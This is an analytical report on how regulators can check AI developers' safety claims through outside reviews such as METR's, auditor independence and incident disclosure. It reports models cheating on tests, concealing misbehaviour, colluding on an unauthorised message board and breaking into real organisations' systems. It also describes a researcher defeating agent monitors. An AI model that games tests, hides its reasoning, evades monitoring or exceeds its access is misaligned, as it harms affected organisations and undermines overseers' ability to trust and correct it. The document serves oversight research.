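Regulators have too few reports from AI developers to sample, but outside reviewers have studied some of them closely. Their reviews show how many of a developer's claims an outsider can check with the access companies now allow. If reviewers can settle only C1, a regulator that commissions more reviews will still have to rely on the developer's word for C3, C4 and C5.

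Much of the public evidence comes from METR, which has evaluated models in partnership with developers since GPT-4 in March 2023. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company that dislikes a review therefore can't withhold a fee, but it could refuse METR access next time.

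### OpenAI's answers about GPT-5

METR evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR measured the model's abilities and used AI to review its reasoning. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, though it also found many cases of the model cheating on the tests. METR then gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the company's answers made METR more confident that neither the test results nor the review of the model's reasoning was misleading.

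Such answers can matter a great deal. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging. If C3 is true, someone who reads the model's reasoning will notice sandbagging 90% of the time. If training has taught the model to keep its plans out of its reasoning, the reader will notice only 10% of the time. Assume the reader never raises a false alarm. When the reader finds nothing, the official's estimate should fall to about 0.5% if she is certain that C3 is true, but only to 4.5% if she is certain that it is false. If she is 80% confident in C3, it should fall to about 1.3%. These estimates differ only because of her confidence in C3, a statement about training that the reader may have no way to check.

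The public never saw the full checklist. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, explained in an online comment that METR had redacted details of the checklist and its exact language, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions, and that OpenAI's review of the text was reasonable because METR did not intend the document as robust formal oversight. This is a fair defence of METR, but an official relying on the answers would need the exact wording, because "we did not train the model to hide its reasoning" is a much weaker statement than C3.

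### Internal models at four companies

METR's next large exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered models that the public couldn't use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down.

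The reviewers tested much of this themselves. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they used six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find such an attack very hard.

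For other facts, the reviewers relied on the companies. METR thought that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the models' architecture prevents them from reasoning at length without writing it down. METR could partly check this claim about the architecture by measuring how much worse the models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. It also relied on the companies' statements that they "did not intentionally train AI reasoning to look legible", which is close to C3. Its account mentions no comparable check on those statements.

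The word "intentionally" also means that the company's statement doesn't cover mistakes. Suppose an engineer writes code to score only a model's final answers, but by mistake it scores the whole transcript, including the chain of thought. The model could then learn to write reasoning that scores well. The company's statement would still be true, but C3 might be false. A reviewer could find such a mistake by reading the scoring code, but not by asking the company what it meant to do.

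The companies could also control much of what the public learned. They could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it needed good working relationships with the companies. However, unlike with some of METR's earlier work, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

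A company could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, as long as it left before approving the release of its non-public information. This recreates the problem in Dye's model, where nobody can tell a firm with bad news from a firm with no news. Suppose six companies had started and the two with the worst monitoring had left. The public would have read about the other four and had no reason to suspect that any were missing. METR's findings about those four would still be sound, but they would be a poor guide to the industry. A regulator could fix this by requiring every developer to take part, or just requiring reviewers to name those that withdrew.

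### A model that cheated on its tests

Even C1, which ought to be the easiest claim for an outsider to check, can be hard to confirm when a model cheats on tests. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model can complete half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

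| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so the reviewers, who had set out to check the model's abilities directly, relied partly on the developer's own tests.

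OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR used both through OpenAI's servers, so it had to trust OpenAI about which model it was testing, much as a regulator would for C2. OpenAI also updated its answers to the questionnaire from the four-company exercise and told METR about some internal incidents. METR doesn't list a log of OpenAI's own test runs among the materials it received, and without one it could hardly have checked C4.

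OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check it only for confidential information, and says it didn't change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

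This right matters most when a review goes badly for the developer. METR's conclusion about Sol was mild, so OpenAI had little reason to object. The episode doesn't show what would have happened if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release. Officials who read favourable reviews published on these terms should remember that unfavourable ones might never have been published.

### Anthropic's risk reports

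Anthropic writes its own reports on the risks from its models and has asked METR to review several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. In its report, Anthropic argued that the risk of two Claude models acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

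Anthropic completed a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though some parts needed more analysis. A reviewer who has the unredacted report can judge whether the public version summarizes it fairly, but can't tell from either version whether the company left something out of both.

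METR was more critical of a report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had partly relied on a survey of its own staff, and METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, its framing, and the lack of detail in its questions. If ten employees out of several hundred answer such a survey and none of them thinks the model could do their job, as many as a quarter of the staff might still think it could. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". This was probably an honest mistake, but an official who had only the summary could not have discovered it.

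METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. So a developer can be right about a model and still give a regulator poor grounds for believing it. An official who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would not have learned how well the company argues its case, which she needs to know before reading the next report.

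The review also had a limit that bears on C4. Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as the company's internal research tests. METR had seen some of this evidence during other work, but it notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

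METR got much deeper access to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the reviewers saw data on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They thought about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but were very unsure of that number.

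METR then compared its findings with another risk report, which Anthropic had published in August, and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the clearest case so far of an outside reviewer using a developer's internal data to contradict its public report. Readers of the public report had little chance of discovering the problem themselves.

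A report can understate progress without containing a false number. Anthropic gave a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document it published with a model called Haiku 5.5. METR's figure on Anthropic's index of test scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The gap is well within the margin of error, but like the problem with C4, it arises because the developer knows about results that outsiders don't.

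The reviewers were also sceptical of evidence that would have made their findings more dramatic. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR had been equally sceptical of the staff survey in May, when the answers suited Anthropic, and this consistency is a good reason to trust its judgement.

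Readers had to trust METR's work because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies move faster. Both reasons are plausible. But METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the data. Outsiders who have only the conclusion should be even more cautious than the researchers who saw the evidence.

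### Why an admission is easier to believe

When METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had cheated or concealed its misbehaviour. METR called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR also gave OpenAI credit for sharing the incidents and for not training against the chain of thought.

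OpenAI's admissions are credible because a company has little to gain from inventing incidents that make its product look bad. Suppose that 40 of 100 developers know of a serious incident, and 24 of them admit it. The other 60 have nothing to admit, so all 24 admissions are true. The remaining 76 developers report no incidents, and 16 of those reports are false. An official can therefore accept an admission almost without question, but if she accepts a clean report from one of these developers, she has about a 21% chance of being wrong.

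Before giving a developer's admission much weight, a regulator has to know what the developer could gain from it. When METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to KSL. News like this may alarm a regulator but attract investors, so a company that tells officials its models are dangerously capable may also be advertising them.

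Even a genuine admission doesn't show that the developer has disclosed everything. Suppose one developer knows of three incidents and reports all three, while another knows of five and leaves out the worst two. The official receives two lists of three. She may even trust the second developer more because it seemed so frank, which gives it a reason to admit some minor incidents and conceal a serious one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, has the same reservation about the report Anthropic published in August. He thought better of the company because it had volunteered so many of its mistakes, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

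METR's inference also requires that success at detecting misbehaviour a model barely hides carries over to misbehaviour it hides well. The reviewers describe Sol's bad tendencies as fairly overt. Catching many overt cases shows that monitoring works to some degree, but not how many well-hidden cases it missed. OpenAI's incidents included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and OpenAI knows only about the attempts that failed.

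METR recognises this problem and says that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is consistent, because finding no misbehaviour can raise both the chance that a model behaves well and the chance that it is hiding something. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model behaves well, a 40% chance that it misbehaves openly, and a 10% chance that it misbehaves only where nobody will notice. If the developer has a good monitoring system and finds nothing, she can rule out open misbehaviour. The chance that the model behaves well then rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance that it is hiding something rises from 10% to 17%.

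The incidents reflect well on OpenAI's monitoring but badly on Sol, and an official shouldn't discount the problems with Sol because the monitoring was good. METR adds that checking whether models are merely getting better at evasion would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test doesn't provide.

### Breaches that developers discovered late

METR published its assessment of Sol on 26 June 2026. About two weeks later, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In *AI #179 Part 1*, Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for leaving the model unsupervised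 for a week with its cyber safeguards lowered.

This doesn't refute METR's inference, which was about detecting catastrophic misalignment, not how quickly OpenAI would notice a break-in. But METR had listed extensive monitoring of internal use as one of OpenAI's good practices. The episode shows that a company can monitor one part of its work well enough to impress an outside reviewer while barely monitoring another.

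In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood then investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

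How to prevent this behavior depends on the agents' motive. If they only wanted the answers, OpenAI could prevent it by storing the answers somewhere safer, but agents that want to know how anyone will score them may look for that information in almost any test. The investigators inferred the motive partly from the agents' reasoning, which is reliable evidence only if OpenAI's training had not taught the agents to disguise it, so even this investigation depended on something like C3.

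METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's monitoring system in the pilot that began on 21 July. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions, they found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. CNA reports that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, so an official who wants to know whether the system works now has to rely on OpenAI's account.

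OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to start a review two days later to look for similar cases. Within a day, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest breach was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and everybody involved believed this.

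In one breach, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the breach. Regulators therefore can't count on victims to report breaches that a developer misses.

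Anthropic later discovered a fourth breach that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff came across the relevant transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR.

| Breach | When it happened | When the developer found out | What came before the discovery |
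|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| Claude models at three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 at a fourth organisation | January | August | Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR |

These dates show how little a regulator can learn from C5. On 22 July, an Anthropic executive who knew of no such breach could have signed a statement saying so. The statement would have been true, because C5 covers only what the developer knows, even though all four breaches had already happened, one of them about six months earlier.

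Anthropic's admission on 30 July was also innocently incomplete. The company spoke against its interest, gave a great deal of detail and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews, but it missed a fourth breach. Nobody has to suspect Anthropic of hiding that breach, since it published that one too. An official who assumed the July disclosure was complete because it was so candid would still have been wrong.

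Heavier penalties for lying would not have revealed these breaches any sooner, because Anthropic didn't know it had anything to report. Reporting deadlines don't help much either. In California and New York, they start to run only when a developer knows of an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred, so a developer that never reads its transcripts may never trigger them. A rule requiring developers to review their transcripts every month would have done more to reveal the January breach.

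### Searching 481 million transcripts

After discovering the fourth breach, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known breaches again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than a statement that the company knows of no further breaches. An official can ask what Anthropic searched, what it looked for and how often the method fails. The four known breaches also provide a rough positive control, because a working method should detect them.

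Four is a small sample, though, and a search that missed 30% of such breaches would still have a 24% chance of finding all four (0.7⁴). Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than a breach nobody had noticed. And because the first scan looked for signs of internet access, it could have missed an incident entirely inside the company, such as an agent altering its own monitoring logs.

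An official could test the method by asking a reviewer to plant, say, 50 realistic fake incidents among the transcripts without telling the people who run the search. If the search found 48, she would have good reason to think it misses few incidents of that kind. She could then replace C5 with a more useful claim stating what the developer searched, when and how, and how many planted incidents the search found. The developer could still leave out some transcripts, but only by misstating what it had searched, which a reviewer with access to the storage system could check.

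### What reviewers want to see next

METR has since asked for access that would bear directly on C3 and C5. In its current proposals, it offers to analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It also wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in the four-company exercise alone. Some came from companies' private reports to METR, so the count covers only incidents that developers noticed and chose to share, plus any that METR and the public record added.

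METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but the only later exercise it lists ran from August to October, which matches the dates of its work at Anthropic. METR is also investigating the recent hacking incidents. According to The Indian Express, that investigation is separate from the report on the pace of Anthropic's research.

An investigation also requires that evidence be preserved. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, to find out whether a model would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has permanently deactivated the research model that attacked Hugging Face. That may have been a sensible precaution, but reviewers can study only what the model did in July unless OpenAI has kept a copy they can run under strict controls.

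## When a second source adds independent evidence

An official who cannot examine the evidence can ask somebody besides the developer's signatory, such as an audit firm or an engineer who worked on the tests. Supporters of the five positions disagree about what she would gain. Hardwig thought that asking a second person about an expert only extends and refines the hearer's reliance on others. Followers of Hume would treat the second person as another witness, whose word counts for more if the two witnesses are unlikely to be wrong together. Those who favour direct checks think an auditor's agreement is worth little unless the auditor has its own evidence. Much of this dispute depends on whether the second person would have disagreed if the developer had been wrong.

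### Goldman's condition

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing a follower agree. Similarly, a rumour heard from four people is no more credible than one heard from a single person if all four got it from the same source.

He turns this into a condition. Let *H* be a claim, such as that a model is harmless, and suppose the developer asserts it. An auditor's agreement is further evidence only if

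P(auditor agrees | developer asserts *H*, and *H* is true) > P(auditor agrees | developer asserts *H*, and *H* is false)

Goldman calls a source a "non-discriminating reflector" of another if it is equally likely to agree whether the other is right or wrong. Such a source may sometimes disagree. Suppose an audit firm approves 80% of safety cases and rejects the rest for missing paperwork. If developers of dangerous models are just as good at paperwork as developers of harmless ones, the official learns nothing about the model from the firm's approval, even though the firm is strict and honest.

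A second source can meet the condition in two ways. It can bypass the first source, as a second eyewitness or a laboratory running its own experiment does. Or it can start from the first source's reasons, look for objections that the first source never considered, and agree only once it has answered them. An auditor who reads only the developer's files can therefore still add independent evidence, as METR did when it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". But the second way can catch only errors that leave some trace in the files, so it is much better suited to finding a bad argument for C1 than a test run that nobody recorded.

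The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume two experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party. That seems right for AI testing, where a small number of specialists read the same papers and borrow one another's methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Two honest auditors who used the same benchmark could therefore both reach the same wrong conclusion.

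### What an auditor adds to a clean report

In the earlier example, a clean report from the developer left the official 93% confident that the model was harmless, but she needed about 95.2% to rely on it. Of 820 models with clean reports, 760 were harmless and 60 were dangerous. The developer's tests had missed the danger in 40 of those 60, and the developer had left out the bad result in the other 20.

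Suppose she now hires an auditor, who also clears the model. How much more confident she should be depends on how often that auditor would clear one of the 60.

| Auditor | Clears harmless models | Clears dangerous models | Official's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the developer's report | 100% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Relies largely on the developer's material | 95% | 80% | 93.8% |
| Reruns all the developer's tests and reports every result | 100% | 67% | 95.0% |
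| Runs tests of its own | 95% | 30% | 97.6% |

The last figure comes from the 722 harmless models and 18 dangerous ones that such an auditor would clear:

P(harmless | both clear it) = (760 × 0.95) / (760 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.30) ≈ 0.98

Only the auditor with its own tests gets the official past her threshold. The auditor that relies largely on the developer's material would object to one dangerous model in five, but it changes her estimate by only about one percentage point. The auditor that reruns the developer's tests finds all 20 concealed results but none of the 40 cases that the tests missed. It leaves her slightly short of her threshold, as she would have been if the developer had been completely candid. This auditor doesn't share the developer's motives, but it uses the same methods, like the official who repeats Volkswagen's laboratory test.

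The auditor does not have to be very good. With the same false alarm rate of 5%, it could clear as many as 60% of the dangerous models and still raise the official's confidence that a model is safe to 95.2%. However, the 60% applies only to dangerous models that the developer has already cleared, and these are probably harder to catch than most. An auditor that misses 30% of all dangerous models might miss 70% of these, particularly if some of them sandbagged the developer's tests and would do the same in the audit.

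An independent auditor also provides stronger evidence when it objects. If the auditor with its own tests raised an alarm, the official's confidence that the model was harmless would fall from 93% to about 48%. An alarm from the auditor that relies on the developer's material would leave it at 76%.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These percentages are invented, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured something similar. Certain factories there had to hire an officially approved private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

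*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, those auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

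Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' reported readings clustered just below the limit. If both sets of figures describe the same factories in the same condition, at least 52 of every 59 violators got a clean audit. A factory that obeyed the limit was then at most about 1.1 times as likely to get a clean audit as one that broke it, so a clean audit was very weak evidence of compliance.

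Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, so the better audits changed how factories behaved as well as what officials knew about them.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat checks mattered most. It also concerned chimney soot, which technicians know how to measure. A second technician with the right instrument can check the first one's reading, but a second tester may be no better than the first at deciding whether an AI model is hiding an ability. A regulator that copied the whole scheme could therefore expect fewer dishonest audits of C1 but about as many mistaken ones.

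### Who chooses and pays the embedded evaluators

Developers currently choose their own outside reviewers. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

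On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter that set minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter's conditions that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

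Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If Accenture's evaluators wrote a damaging report on Claude, they could hurt sales of a product that their colleagues help customers use. This doesn't show that they would hold back, and Accenture's reputation is a reason for them not to, but it gives an official less reason to expect them to object if Anthropic were wrong.

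The letter's third condition is weaker than it looks, because an auditor's pay can influence its findings even if no contract links the two. Auditors of factories in Gujarat could guess what would happen to next year's fee if this year's reading was high. The conditions AFP lists would not rule out that arrangement. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, although it said when it announced the partnership that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. A common pool would be affordable. If ten developers each released two models a year and every moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit cost $1 million, the pool would need $20 million a year, a tenth of the yearly average of Anthropic's pledge to the Accenture partnership.

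A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asked that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it might well meet Anthropic's standard but not the researchers'.

### Whether METR is independent

METR, which Anthropic has given employee-like access, better meets the open letter's conditions. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating without a developer's goodwill. Critics still doubt its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and quotes METR's own disclosure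 that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges adds that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

Goldman's condition suggests a more direct way to judge this, which is to check whether METR disagrees with Anthropic when it has grounds to. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A blind follower would not have written that, and friendship with Anthropic's staff evidently didn't stop METR from contradicting them in public, at least while the company was still inviting criticism. But one disagreement can't show how often METR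 would object to a false claim, and that is harder to judge when a finding threatens a release that matters a great deal to the company.

METR also depends on Anthropic for some facts. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see the models' architecture, or basic design, although METR's earlier case for monitoring models' reasoning rested partly on it. If Anthropic is wrong about the architecture, METR may be wrong too, and their agreement on C1 would rest on the same error.

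### When developers control what reviewers publish

Independent reviewers can still mislead an official if a developer decides which of them she hears from. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose subject is closest to C1, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

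Suppose three reviewers separately examine the model in the example, each with its own tests, and the developer allows only one favourable report to appear. A dangerous model that has got past the developer has a 66% chance of passing at least one of the three reviews (1 − 0.7³). An official who thinks there was only one reviewer will be 98% confident that the model is harmless. She should be 95.1% confident, which is just below her threshold. She makes this error even though each reviewer was independent and honest and the report she read was accurate. A register of reviews, like the register of tests, would fix this by showing her how many reports to expect.

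Negotiations over such terms continued in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that description of its discussions in general, but said it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

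OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research in November limits what an evaluator can repeat in a different way. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, and one claim it will assess is that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, which is close to C3. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, which is valuable because readers can then treat the refusal as evidence. But if OpenAI does attest, an engineer's account is published as OpenAI's own statement, and readers can no longer count her as a second source.

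### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Some lawmakers want the government to license private verifiers of AI safety. AI Frontiers describes several such plans, in which the government sets safety outcomes and independent verifiers compete to certify that developers meet them. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier that reports to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that allows up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability.

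Private verifiers are closer to the technology than any public agency, and competition is supposed to keep their standards up to date. However, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these plans, so the verifiers would also compete to please the companies they certify. Licensing may not prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors were officially approved too. A regulator could keep the licences but assign a verifier to each developer and have someone else repeat a sample of the verifier's tests. Random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, since there may be only four or five organisations capable of the work, but developers would no longer choose their own verifiers.

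Compulsory insurance, the alternative that AI Frontiers prefers, would give the insurer a financial reason to disagree with a developer that is wrong, but it wouldn't give the insurer any evidence. An insurer that sets premiums from the developer's own safety case is much like the auditor that relies largely on the developer's material. An official would want to know what the insurer tested before treating an insurance policy as a reason to believe C1.

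### What employees can reveal

Employees know much more about C3, C4 and C5 than an auditor who arrives after training has finished. The engineer who wrote the scoring code knows whether it read the chain of thought, and the one who ran the virology test remembers the fourth run. An employee who handled a monitoring alert may know why nobody called it an incident. Each saw the event firsthand, which is the first of Goldman's two routes to independence.

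Employees can also be wrong. Each may know about only one stage of training, and a person with a grievance may exaggerate. Three employees who heard about an incident from the same colleague count as one witness. An official can reduce these problems by asking where the evidence is, as well as what it shows. If an engineer says that the fourth run scored above the threshold and names the file, the official can demand the file, and the engineer's motives hardly matter. This also reduces the developer's control over which evidence the official sees, because someone else has told the official where to look.

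How much a reviewer can learn from employees' silence depends on how likely they were to speak up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has had a serious incident it hasn't reported, that two employees would know about it, and that a reviewer interviews both. If each employee has a 60% chance of mentioning such an incident, the reviewer has an 84% chance of hearing about it. Two interviews that reveal nothing would then lower the chance of an unreported incident to about 4%. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance of mentioning it to 20%, the reviewer's chance of hearing about it falls to 36%, and two interviews that reveal nothing would lower the chance of an unreported incident only to about 14%.

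### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and Wang had campaigned for slower development.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. After a news story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, the company began investigating the leak. It suspected the three researchers of passing information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face work. OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing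 messages with him on Signal. Greenblatt denies having given confidential information to reporters.

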